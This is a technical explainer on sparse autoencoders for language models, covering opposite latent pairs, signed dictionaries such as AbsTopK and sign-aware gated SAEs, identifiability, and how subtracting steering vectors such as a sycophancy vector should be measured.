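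Two quantities might each take the values 0, 1 and 2. The first is 0 on 70 percent of tokens, 1 on 20 percent and 2 on 10 percent, so it is usually at its resting value of 0. The second is 0 on 30 percent, 1 on 40 percent and 2 on 30 percent.

| Bias | Latents needed | Average activation, first quantity | Average activation, second quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One, upward | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Two, opposite | 0.8 | 0.6 |
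| 2 | One, downward | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The median of the first quantity is 0, which is also its minimum, so a single latent is enough. The median of the second is 1, and the best code has two opposite latents, each active on 30 percent of tokens. In general, one latent is enough when the lowest or the highest value alone accounts for more than half of the data.

The same threshold follows from the penalty. Let $q$ be the share of tokens at the minimum, and suppose the SAE has only an upward latent. Raising the bias by $\epsilon$ above the minimum saves $2\lambda(1-q)\epsilon$ in penalty on the other tokens and costs $q\epsilon^2$ in error on the tokens at the minimum. The best compromise leaves those tokens with an error of

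$$\epsilon = \lambda\,\frac{1-q}{q}$$

A downward latent could correct this error, but using it adds a penalty of $2\lambda$ per unit of activation. It therefore lowers the loss only if $\epsilon$ is greater than $\lambda$, which happens when $q$ is below one half.

Using more than two latents never helps, because a line has only two directions. A third latent would have to point the same way as one of the others and could only take over some of its activation. When Dorrell optimised a code with ten latents by gradient descent, only two ended up active, and their responses matched the predicted ones.

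In this solution, each latent in a pair can also be active on at most half of the tokens, because the bias is at the median. Tokens within $\lambda$ of the bias activate neither latent. Dorrell notes that this agrees with the dense latents found in Gemma, which are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens.

The derivation doesn't apply directly to the SAEs in which researchers found the pairs. These are TopK SAEs, which limit how many latents are active but don't penalize how strongly they activate. A pair can still help, because values near the bias need no latent, which lets another latent be active instead. Real activations also vary in thousands of dimensions, and noise from other features means that half of the tokens will never all have exactly the same value.

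The derivation still helps interpret the measurements. A latent that is active on 40 percent of tokens doesn't need an opposite partner if the quantity it tracks is at its resting value on the other 60 percent. Most latents this dense do have a partner, so the quantities they track probably have no resting value that most tokens share. One example is distance from the last period, which every token has. Whether a text is in Korean does have a shared resting value, because most texts are not in Korean.

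### What comes from the model and what comes from the SAE

The model's residual stream varies along certain lines on most tokens. The SAE splits each of these lines into two latents because its activations can't be negative, and it also determines where the split falls.

Dorrell's result shows that the cut need not reflect anything in the model. Suppose a direction encodes a token's position in the text, from 1 to 1,000, and the model uses this as one positive number. The best SAE code would put its zero near 500 and use one latent for early positions and another for late ones. The two latents would have an antipodality score near 1 and seem to have opposite meanings, although nothing in the model changes at 500. Using texts with a different median position would move the cut.

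A high score also doesn't show whether a pair of latents represents one quantity or two. In the toy model, two unrelated features that are never active together can share a dimension without increasing the loss, however often each is active. An SAE trained on such a dimension could learn the same kind of pair as it does for a single quantity that varies in both directions.

The lines along which opposite pairs lie also depend partly on the SAE. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, SAEs trained from different random starting points find the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Suppose a model stores position and topic along perpendicular axes. An SAE could use one pair of latents for each axis, or two pairs along the diagonals. In the diagonal case, a token with a position of 2 and a topic value of −2 would have 0 on one diagonal and about 2.8 on the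 other. The reconstruction would be just as good, but one latent would respond to "late in the text and on the first topic", which has no simple label. Sun and colleagues warn that their dense latents may span the model's own dense features without lining up with them. They could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and such mixing may be one reason.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar instability in the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, this direction accounts for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance, because a few activations are enormous. A TopK SAE can reconstruct it with one latent that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel in every other direction. Both options fit equally well, so different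 training runs produce different combinations. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on total activation, the share of those 50 that matched rose from 6 to 95 percent. The penalty favours latents that point along the component, because partly aligned ones need more total activation to produce the same reconstruction.

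Results were more stable for Gemma 2 2B, where two latents closely aligned with the first principal component recurred in every run. Delisle and Tan measured alignment by the squared cosine, which is the same for a direction and its reverse, so their result doesn't show whether the two latents point in opposite directions. But Sun and colleagues had found an opposite pair along the same component in the Gemma Scope SAEs, so these two latents are probably such a pair. If so, the line they share is a property of the model, and different SAEs recover it.

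An SAE can also learn only one latent for a pair of opposite features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features were known, including several antipodal pairs. For five of those pairs, the SAE learned a single latent along the shared line, which was active for the feature in its positive direction and never for the opposite one. Comparing directions alone counted both features as recovered, with almost perfect matches, but the latent had no effect on the second feature. The paper attributes this to the geometry of superposition and argues that no improvement in the SAE would fix it. That seems too strong, since a second latent with the opposite direction would represent the missing feature. In another toy model, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE without negative latents did learn a separate direction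 for each feature when it had twice as many latents as pairs. A latent without an opposite may therefore mean that there is no opposite feature, or that the SAE failed to learn it.

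## Sparse autoencoders that allow negative activations

Zhu and colleagues designed AbsTopK because they think forbidding negative activations splits contrasts such as male and female into two latents, or loses one side. They suggest this may be one reason simpler methods have steered models better than SAEs. A risk of allowing negative activations is that a single latent can represent two unrelated features, one for each sign.

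### How a penalty determines the activation function

SAEs approximate an older method, dictionary learning, which looks for a dictionary $D$ whose entries can reconstruct each activation vector $x$ a few at a time. For a fixed dictionary, the best code $z$ minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - (Dz + b)\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

where $R$ is a penalty that favours sparse codes. There is usually no direct formula for the minimum, but the proximal gradient method approaches it in steps. Each step first adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error, which gives a vector $u$. It then replaces $u$ with a nearby code that has a lower penalty:

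$$\text{prox}(u) = \arg\min_z\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - u\rVert^2 + \lambda R(z)$$

If the code starts at zero and the step size is 1, the first adjustment gives $u = D^\top(x - b)$. Zhu and colleagues stop after this step and learn a matrix $W$ in place of $D$ and a free bias $b_e$ in place of $-D^\top b$. The result, $z = \text{prox}(W^\top x + b_e)$, is an SAE encoder, and the penalty determines its activation function.

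Suppose first that the penalty is the total activation and that $z$ can't be negative. Each entry is the value of $z$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2}(z-u)^2 + \lambda z$. The derivative, $z - u + \lambda$, is zero at $z = u - \lambda$. If that value is negative, the best allowed choice is 0. The solution is therefore $\max(u - \lambda, 0)$, which is a ReLU with a shifted threshold.

If the penalty is instead a fixed $\lambda$ for every active latent, keeping $u$ adds $\lambda$ to the loss and setting it to zero adds $u^2/2$. Keeping it gives a lower loss when $u$ is above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, which gives JumpReLU. With a limit of $k$ active latents and no other penalty, the best code is given by TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest positive entries. This is because zeroing an entry adds $u^2/2$ to the loss, and negative entries have to become zero anyway.

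Without the condition $z \geq 0$, the same calculations treat $u$ and $-u$ alike:

| Penalty | Negative values forbidden | Negative values allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$ per unit of activation | ReLU: $\max(u-\lambda, 0)$ | Soft thresholding: move $u$ towards 0 by $\lambda$, stopping at 0 |
| $\lambda$ per active latent | JumpReLU: keep $u$ if $u \geq \sqrt{2\lambda}$ | Keep $u$ if $\lvert u\rvert \geq \sqrt{2\lambda}$ |
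| At most $k$ active latents | TopK: keep the $k$ largest positive values | AbsTopK: keep the $k$ largest magnitudes |

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a pre-activation of −3 becomes 0 under ReLU and JumpReLU, −2.5 under soft thresholding, and −3 under the two-sided version of JumpReLU.

The derivation shows that non-negativity is an optional part of the penalty, but not that codes are better without it. It also relies on stopping after one step, which gives the exact minimum only if the dictionary's vectors are orthogonal. They can't all be orthogonal in an SAE with more latents than dimensions.

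### Why P signed latents should face 2P unsigned ones

Suppose four latents at right angles have the pre-activations in the first row below, and the SAE may keep two of them:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 2.5 | −3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | |
| TopK | 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 9.16 |
| AbsTopK | 2.5 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |

AbsTopK has a much lower error, but only because this TopK SAE has no latent for the reverse of latent 2. If training had produced one, that latent's pre-activation would be 3. TopK would keep the 3 and the 2.5, and its error would also be 1.60.

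The same trick works for a whole dictionary. We can replace each signed latent with an opposite pair of unsigned ones, like the pairs among dense latents, with pre-activations $u$ and $-u$. The $k$ largest values among the $2P$ unsigned latents are then the $k$ largest magnitudes among the $P$ signed ones, so the two SAEs reconstruct every input identically. An SAE with $2P$ unsigned latents can't always be converted to one with $P$ signed latents, because its latents don't have to form opposite pairs.

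Counting the possible codes gives the same answer. With two latents active, four unsigned latents allow 6 patterns. Four signed latents allow 24, because each of those 6 pairs can take 4 combinations of signs. Eight unsigned latents also allow 24, after excluding from the 28 possible pairs the 4 that consist of a latent and its own reverse.

Comparing signed and unsigned SAEs with the same number of latents is fair if the concern is memory, because allowing a sign adds almost no parameters. But this comparison can't show that a model's features are signed. The signed SAE has twice as many directions available, and extra directions reduce the error whether the SAE uses them for opposites or for unrelated features. Zhu and colleagues gave every SAE 16 times as many latents as the model has dimensions, so they didn't compare a signed SAE with $P$ latents to an unsigned one with $2P$.

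### AbsTopK on four language models

Zhu and colleagues trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on two middle layers each of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most levels of sparsity. It also usually preserved the model's predictions best when they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. Both results are expected because AbsTopK has twice as many directions as the other two.

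They then ran six benchmark tests at each of the eight layers. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. Its most consistent advantage was on two tests that delete selected latents and measure the effect on a classifier. In one, the classifier learns to distinguish professors from nurses using examples in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The researchers set the SAE latents that carry gender to zero and measure how much of the classifier's bias disappears. On layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK removed 35 percent of the removable bias and TopK removed 26 percent.

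Dictionary size may matter here too. If an unsigned SAE has one latent for male and another for female, a researcher must delete two latents to remove what a signed SAE can store in one. A test that deletes the same number of latents from each SAE would then favour the signed one.

Their example of a signed latent, number 15741, is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in pairs of sentences that differ only in that word, such as "The man who had traveled across" and "The woman who had traveled across". A gender axis should behave this way, but an SAE for one of the larger models has tens of thousands of latents, and some of them would probably separate any given pair of words like this. The sentences don't show whether the latent also separates "king" from "queen", or what else makes it strongly negative.

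The baseline for steering was difference in means, which subtracts the average activation on one set of labeled texts from the average on another and uses the result as a steering vector. HarmBench tests how a model responds to harmful requests, and higher scores here mean safer responses. MMLU tests general knowledge, so a lower score is a side effect of steering.

| Model, layer | Test | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference in means |
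|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
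| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

AbsTopK beats both unsigned SAEs in every row. It beats difference in means on HarmBench only at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, and the two methods differ by at most 0.3 points on MMLU. "Comparable" is a fair description, which is still notable because the SAE was trained without labels. However, the table provides little evidence about negative activations, because all the steering aims at safer responses and a latent with one useful direction would be enough for that.

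### Sign-aware gated SAEs

The comparison with twice as many unsigned latents came in May 2026, in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. The design starts from a side effect of ReLU SAEs that the derivation makes visible. A penalty on total activation subtracts $\lambda$ from every active latent, so the activations come out too small. Gated SAEs avoid this by deciding separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. (Their gates are unrelated to those of SwiGLU neurons.)

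The sign-aware version lets the gate open in either direction. In its simplest form, each latent computes a projection $t = d \cdot (x - b_d)$ and a gate value $\pi = \alpha t + \beta$, and its activation is

$$a = \begin{cases} \text{ReLU}(g\,t + m) & \text{if } \pi > \delta \\ -\text{ReLU}(-g\,t + m) & \text{if } \pi < -\delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\delta$, the gain $g$ and the offsets $\beta$ and $m$ are learned. With $\alpha = g = \delta = 1$ and both offsets at zero, projections of 3, 0.6 and −2 give activations of 3, 0 and −2. Soft thresholding with $\lambda = 1$ would give 2, 0 and −1. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't shrink the activation. A second reconstruction loss trains the gate. Without that loss, about 98 percent of latents never became active.

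The original design had separate thresholds and gains for positive and negative activations. Sharing them between the two signs did not reduce the variance explained, which was 71.9 percent with shared parameters and 71.7 percent with separate ones.

The expected equivalence held almost exactly on artificial data generated from 128 random axes, with positive and negative values on each. A sign-aware SAE with 128 latents had a reconstruction error of 0.00996, the same as an unsigned gated SAE with 256. An unsigned SAE with 128 latents had an error of 0.01298 and barely captured the negative values. These conditions were ideal for the sign-aware design because every feature had two signs.

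The test on real language models used the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream in the middle of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. It compared 16,384 signed latents with 32,768 unsigned ones, with about 64 latents active per token. $R^2$ is the share of the variance that an SAE explains. The counts of live latents are calculated from the reported shares of latents that never become active.

| Model | Activations | Live signed latents | Live unsigned latents | $R^2$, signed minus unsigned |
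|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | MLP output | 16,400 | 8,600 | +0.016 |
| | Attention output | 7,000 | 2,600 | −0.008 |
| | Residual stream | 16,400 | 15,000 | +0.0005 |
| SmolLM3-3B | MLP output | 16,400 | 5,900 | +0.022 |
| | Attention output | 11,100 | 1,900 | −0.007 |
| | Residual stream | 13,800 | 14,200 | −0.001 |

The signed SAEs matched unsigned ones that were nominally twice as large. But so many unsigned latents were dead that the larger dictionary had more live latents in only one of the six cases, and only slightly more. Doubling the unsigned dictionary hardly helped, and on SmolLM3-3B's MLP outputs, the unsigned SAE with 32,768 latents explained less variance than the one with 16,384. The experiment therefore shows that the sign-aware recipe keeps many more latents in use, which is valuable, but not that $P$ signed latents perform as well as $2P$ live unsigned ones.

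The training recipe also mattered more than whether the SAE allowed negative activations in a comparison at equal size. With 32,768 latents on Pythia-1B's MLP outputs, the sign-aware SAE explained 74.1 percent of the variance, the unsigned gated SAE 71.1 percent, and AbsTopK 66.6 percent. AbsTopK explained less than the unsigned SAE despite having twice as many directions and no dead latents. The three SAEs differ in their encoders and losses as well as in the signs they allow.

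How much a sign can save depends on how many features have opposites. If a share $p$ of $N$ features come in opposite pairs, an unsigned SAE needs $N$ latents and a signed one needs

$$N\left(1 - \frac{p}{2}\right)$$

If each pair of opposed features shares one latent, a dictionary for 1,000 features, 10 percent of which are paired, needs 950 latents. The dictionary can shrink by half only if every feature has an opposite. The sign-aware design adds only three parameters to the 2,048 each latent already has, so it would save parameters overall if as few as 0.3 percent of features were paired.

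### Whether signed dictionaries are more repeatable

Another reason to allow negative values is that training an SAE twice on the same data often produces different latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs give nearly the same dictionary and the same codes, apart from the order and signs of the latents. The signs don't matter because the choice of which end of a signed latent to call positive is arbitrary, as it is for a gated neuron.

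Their identifiable SAE starts from AbsTopK and adds a penalty that discourages overlapping latents. For each input, it takes the $2k$ latents with the largest pre-activations in magnitude and computes

$$\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos^2(d_i, d_j)$$

This overlap is zero if the decoder vectors are all at right angles. When vectors overlap, different combinations of latents can reconstruct the same input about equally well, so even two SAEs with identical dictionaries can produce different codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that if two SAEs reconstruct well enough, have little overlap, and the data is varied enough, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree.

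Squaring the cosine makes two opposite latents count as a complete overlap, as duplicates do. Nelson and colleagues list such pairs among the obstacles to identifiability. This makes sense for codes that can be negative, because $3d$ could be 3 times $d$ or −3 times $-d$. The case is weaker for nonnegative codes, because the alternatives to 3 times $d$ all use both latents, for example 5 times $d$ plus 2 times $-d$. A limit on active latents therefore already favours the code that uses only $d$.

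A second version also replaces the one-step encoder with five steps. Each step feeds the previous code back in, so the encoder can correct for the overlap that a single step ignores. Nelson and colleagues trained all four kinds of SAE several times on activations from Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, with 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time:

| Activations | SAE | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity between runs | Overlap of active latents between runs |
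|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| | With penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| | With penalty and five steps | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
| | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| | With penalty | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| | With penalty and five steps | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

Allowing negative values made the dictionary more repeatable in both models. In Pythia-160M, it also greatly increased the overlap between the latents active in different runs. The penalty raised that overlap further only in DINOv2. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstructions but the least repeatable codes, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to difficulties in optimisation.

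The reconstruction errors contradict Zhu and colleagues' findings. AbsTopK did worse than TopK on both models, even though it had twice as many directions in a dictionary of the same size. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain this. For one, they trained longer, using 512 million tokens for Pythia-160M, while Zhu and colleagues used about 123 million per SAE. AbsTopK might learn faster than TopK at first, but nobody has tested this.

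The two groups also got different results on gender-bias tests. Nelson and colleagues measured 0.381 for TopK and 0.330 for AbsTopK, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that AbsTopK did better at all eight layers they tested. Nelson and colleagues suspect that deleting latents favours TopK because zero clearly means absence in TopK. That can't be the whole explanation, since Zhu and colleagues deleted latents too.

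AbsTopK reconstructed artificial data much better than TopK, with an error of 0.318 compared with 0.447. But Nelson and colleagues generated those data from 4,096 directions with normally distributed activations, so every feature was equally likely to be positive or negative. TopK would have needed 8,192 latents, two for each direction, to represent them all. On real activations, TopK did better than AbsTopK, which is some evidence that most features of real models don't have this symmetry.

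### The case for non-negative codes

If latents can only add, a researcher can read a code as a list of what is present. With signed latents, a code might represent a room with a table and a lamp as "furnished living room" minus "sofa". Both kinds of code can be accurate, but in the signed one, "furnished living room" adds a sofa that isn't there. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* mentions non-negative factorisation, an older family of methods that enforces a structure of parts by allowing only addition.

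The argument carries over to SAEs only in part. Classical non-negative factorisation forbids negative entries in the parts as well as the codes, so nothing can cancel. An SAE's decoder vectors can have entries of either sign, so two unsigned latents can cancel in some dimensions, as happened when several latents shared GPT-2's first principal component. Unsigned codes remove the need to ask what the negative of a latent means, but they don't guarantee that every active latent corresponds to something in the text.

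A stronger argument is that many features have no opposite. Negative values have no natural meaning for a latent that represents Korean text, but AbsTopK keeps the $k$ pre-activations with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign. If features that overlap with Korean push the latent's pre-activation down to −2, that interference can take one of the $k$ places from a real signal. ReLU and TopK discard negative interference, which is also how the toy model tolerates it.

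Training can also put an unrelated feature on the unused side. The sign-aware paper calculates what this costs. Suppose two features never occur together, are equally important, and have directions with a cosine of $c \leq 0$. A single signed latent that serves both loses at least this share of their squared length:

$$\frac{1 + c}{2}$$

A signed latent can combine two features with exactly opposite directions without loss, whatever the features mean. The loss is 25 percent if the cosine between the directions is −0.5, and 50 percent if they are at right angles. An SAE with too few latents may still combine features despite such a loss. An unsigned latent can't represent two features with opposite directions, so non-negativity keeps the toy model's antipodal pairs in separate latents. A description of the texts that most activate an unsigned latent covers its whole range, while a signed latent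 needs two descriptions, so $P$ signed latents need as many descriptions as $2P$ unsigned ones.

Zhu and colleagues can reply that an unsigned SAE doesn't show which two latents belong together. Someone who finds a latent for one end of an axis has to search for its partner, which may not exist. Allowing negative activations does make the dense opposite pairs disappear, as Dorrell reports.

For an ordinary contrast such as gender, though, allowing negative activations saves few latents. In the motivating example, "man" combines a latent for people with one for male, and "woman" combines the same people latent with one for female. Suppose an SAE has to represent 50 pairs of nouns such as king and queen. A separate latent for each word would take 100 latents. One latent for each pair plus one each for male and female would take 52, and replacing the last two with a signed gender latent would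 reduce this to 51. Most of the gain comes from sharing the contrast among the nouns, which an unsigned SAE can do too. With either kind of SAE, sharing means each word needs two active latents instead of one, so the preference for a separate latent per word remains.

### How many signed latents have related ends

The sign-aware paper includes the most careful count so far. The researchers sampled 150 latents that had both positive and negative activations, 25 from each of the six sets of activations, and collected 12 passages for each side. Two language models described each side and then classified the relation between the two. The models were not told which side was positive or which kind of SAE the passages came from.

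The judges agreed on a verdict for 135 latents. They found opposite meanings on the two sides of only 2 of these (1.5 percent), one of which was a Pythia-1B latent that contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plural ones. They found the two sides unrelated in 64 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent when the researchers paired sides from different latents at random. The figure was 59 percent for AbsTopK latents and 63 percent for nearly opposite pairs of unsigned latents.

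The judges may have missed some relations. They recognised a connection in only 75 percent of cases when both sets of passages came from the same side of a latent, and both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36 percent of the signed latents. But the judges correctly classified all four test cases with clear opposites, and poor judgment alone wouldn't explain why real latents looked so much like random pairings. The researchers note that the training objective rewards combining features that rarely occur together, whether or not their meanings are opposite.

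A much higher figure comes from Zhu and colleagues. According to an online summary of the version they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged latents from Gemma 2 2B as follows:

| Judgment, layer 12 | AbsTopK | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful at both ends | 29.7% | 5.3% |
| Opposite meanings at the two ends | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| Meaningful at one end | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| No clear meaning | 13.9% | 15.9% |

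The second row is a subset of the first. TopK latents are never negative, so the TopK figures presumably refer to negative pre-activations. Results at layer 16 were similar, with 21.5 percent opposites for AbsTopK.

If a fifth of all AbsTopK latents had opposite ends, about six of the 30 in the blinded audit should have had them, but opposition was rare in every kind of SAE the audit covered. Differences in the models and SAEs could explain some of the gap, and so could the judging. A language model given two lists of passages and the option to answer "opposite" may find a contrast between almost any two topics. Random pairings measure that tendency. TopK's negative pre-activations are a poor substitute because most have no clear theme to contrast with anything.

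Even on the higher estimate, most AbsTopK latents don't have opposite meanings for their positive and negative activations. Yet in the sign-aware paper's benchmark, every AbsTopK latent on MLP outputs and in the residual stream was active often enough with each sign for the researchers to measure both. Frequent use of both signs therefore doesn't show that a latent's two signs have opposite meanings. Among sign-aware latents in the half-size dictionaries, the share active often enough with both signs ranged from 8 percent in SmolLM3-3B's residual stream to 77 percent on its MLP outputs.

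The two ends of a latent can still have opposite effects. For 146 of the sampled latents, the researchers set the activation to a strongly positive value and then a strongly negative one, and compared how each changed the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. A score of 1 means one setting exactly reverses the other's pattern of changes, and −1 means both cause the same pattern. The latents averaged 0.83. Random directions of the same length averaged between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way along them disrupted the model in similar ways.

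Pairs of nearly opposite unsigned latents scored between −0.38 and −0.71, and the paper concludes that such a pair doesn't act as one axis. But if two decoder vectors were exactly opposite, activating one and then the other would be essentially the same intervention as moving a signed latent in both directions. The pairs probably scored low because they weren't opposite enough, so they are a poor test of what unsigned SAEs can represent.

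Opposite effects on the output also don't require related inputs. One signed latent in Pythia-1B is positive on sentences about groups that campaign for education reform and negative on sentences about companies owned by Rupert Murdoch. Raising it might make certain words more likely and lowering it might make them less likely, although the topics aren't opposites. The paper selected this latent as an illustration. The AI assistant that wrote the descriptions could see the signs, but it still described two neighbouring topics rather than a contrast.

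## Steering with a negated direction

Researchers also push models along a direction and then against it to see what a network does with a negative value, which a list of inputs can't show. In the sign-aware study, strongly positive and strongly negative values of a latent had nearly opposite effects on the next token. Longer outputs are harder to interpret. If a chatbot flatters its users less after a researcher subtracts a flattery vector, it may have become critical or neutral, or it may have stopped writing sensible sentences.

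### Subtracting, removing and setting

Let $v$ be a direction of length one and $p = v \cdot h$ the residual stream's projection on it. Several different operations can suppress or reverse what lies along $v$:

| Operation | New residual stream | From $p = 3$ | From $p = 0$ | From $p = -4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add $5v$ | $h + 5v$ | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Subtract $5v$ | $h - 5v$ | −2 | −5 | −9 |
| Remove the component | $h - p\,v$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
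| Set the projection to −2 | $h + (-2 - p)\,v$ | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Multiply the projection by −1 | $h - 2p\,v$ | −3 | 0 | 4 |

If the projection is 3, removing the direction lowers it to 0, and subtracting 5 units of the direction lowers it to −2. If the projection is 0, removal changes nothing, but subtraction still lowers it to −5. Removal therefore tests whether the model's behavior depends on the component already present, while subtraction can introduce a negative component that wasn't there before.

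Setting the projection to a fixed value between −4 and 3 lowers a projection of 3 but raises one of −4. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) calls this problem a sign flip and avoids it by adding each latent's decoder vector with the same coefficient in every context.

An SAE latent's activation $z$ usually differs from the projection on its decoder vector $d$. Setting the latent to zero subtracts $z\,d$. If a threshold or overlap with other latents makes the latent's activation 2 when the projection is 3, a projection of 1 remains. If the latent is already off, setting it to zero changes nothing, whatever the projection is. Setting it to −2 subtracts $(z + 2)\,d$, so it has an effect even on inputs where the latent was off.

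The effects of removal and multiplication also depend on where zero lies. In the earlier gender example, texts about men had a projection of 4, texts about women 2, and neutral texts 3. Removing the component moves all of them to 0, which is further from neutral than the texts about women were. Removal might then push texts strongly towards the female end instead of erasing gender. Moving every text to 3 would erase gender better. Subtracting a fixed vector avoids this problem because it shifts every text by the same amount wherever zero is.

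Steering vectors don't always have length one, so coefficients from different studies aren't comparable. Subtracting a vector of length 30 with a coefficient of 2 lowers the activation's projection onto that vector's direction by 60. The experiments below use coefficients from 0.06 to 2,000, but a larger coefficient doesn't necessarily mean stronger steering.

### Opposite trait, absence or damage

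Take sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Someone subtracts a sycophancy vector and measures how often the model agrees with users' claims. These invented percentages show three things that could happen:

| Model | Agrees with false claims | Agrees with true claims | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60 | 95 | 99 |
| Sycophancy absent | 5 | 95 | 99 |
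| Opposite trait | 5 | 20 | 99 |
| Damaged text | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A benchmark that contains only false claims gives a 5 percent agreement rate for all three steered models: the one without sycophancy, the contrarian one and the incoherent one. It needs true claims to distinguish the first two, because the contrarian model disagrees even when the user is right. It also needs a separate measure of coherence, because incoherent answers count as not agreeing.

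A dose-response curve, which plots the model's behaviour against the steering coefficient, is more informative than a test at a single strength. If subtracting the direction only removes the trait, the trait score should fall and then level off once none of the trait is left. If the direction has a meaningful opposite end, a measure of the opposite trait should rise with stronger subtraction for as long as the text stays coherent. If the trait score falls only where coherence also collapses, the steering is probably just damaging the model's output.

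Results with positive coefficients show why the second measure is necessary. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested coefficients from 1 to 20 on many kinds of traits and found that the expression of a trait typically rose at small coefficients, peaked and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. Adding too much of a trait's vector can therefore reduce the trait. With negative coefficients, suppressing the trait and damaging the output both lower the trait score, so the curve has no peak to show where suppression gives way to damage.

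With both halves of the curve, a researcher can split the effect into a part that reverses with the sign and a part that doesn't. If $f(c)$ is the trait score at coefficient $c$, the two parts are

$$\text{odd} = \frac{f(c) - f(-c)}{2}, \qquad \text{even} = \frac{f(c) + f(-c)}{2} - f(0)$$

If a model scores 50 without steering, 80 with positive steering and 20 with negative steering, the odd part of the steering effect is 30 and the even part is 0. If it scores 20 with either sign, the odd part is 0 and the even part is −30, as one would expect if steering damages the model. Kozlowski and Boutyline averaged positive and negative steering along antonym axes in a way that kept only the odd part, so their averages couldn't reveal this kind of damage.

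The even part of a steering effect, which is the same whether the direction is added or subtracted, can also come from the limits of the scoring scale. A trait that scores 5 out of 100 can rise by 95 points but fall by only 5. To test suppression fairly, a researcher has to start from prompts that bring out the trait.

Some of the damage from steering is the same for both signs, because the stream is rescaled before later layers. When the added vector is at a right angle to the stream, this rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream, as it does with the pair of latents that tracks entropy. If the vector is $\alpha$ times as long as the stream, the rest keeps $1/\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$ of its size, which is 89 percent at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 62 percent at $\alpha = 1.25$. Random vectors of the same length have this effect too, so they make a useful control.

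The effect of steering should also be measured at more than one strength in each direction. Hewitt trained a vector that made a model perform different tasks when scaled to four different lengths, so behaviour at one strength may not predict behaviour at another. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produced one task, but whose sum produced an unrelated third task. So subtracting the vectors for two traits at once won't necessarily suppress both traits, even if subtracting each vector alone suppresses its own trait.

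### Contrastive activation addition

Many current steering experiments descend from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Rimsky, now Panickssery, and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the recipe. For each multiple-choice question $x_i$, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) appends an answer that matches the behaviour, $y_i^+$, and separately one that doesn't, $y_i^-$, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

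$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h(x_i, y_i^+) - h(x_i, y_i^-)\big)$$

Because both inputs contain the same question, much of what they share cancels. The examples also determine what the negative end is supposed to represent. $-s$ points from flattery towards correction if every non-matching answer corrects the user's mistake, but towards blandness if those answers are bland.

The two answers in each pair may also differ in ways other than sycophancy. For example, if most of the sycophantic answers are option A, the vector partly encodes "option A". Adding the vector could then make the model less sycophantic on questions where the sycophantic answer is B.

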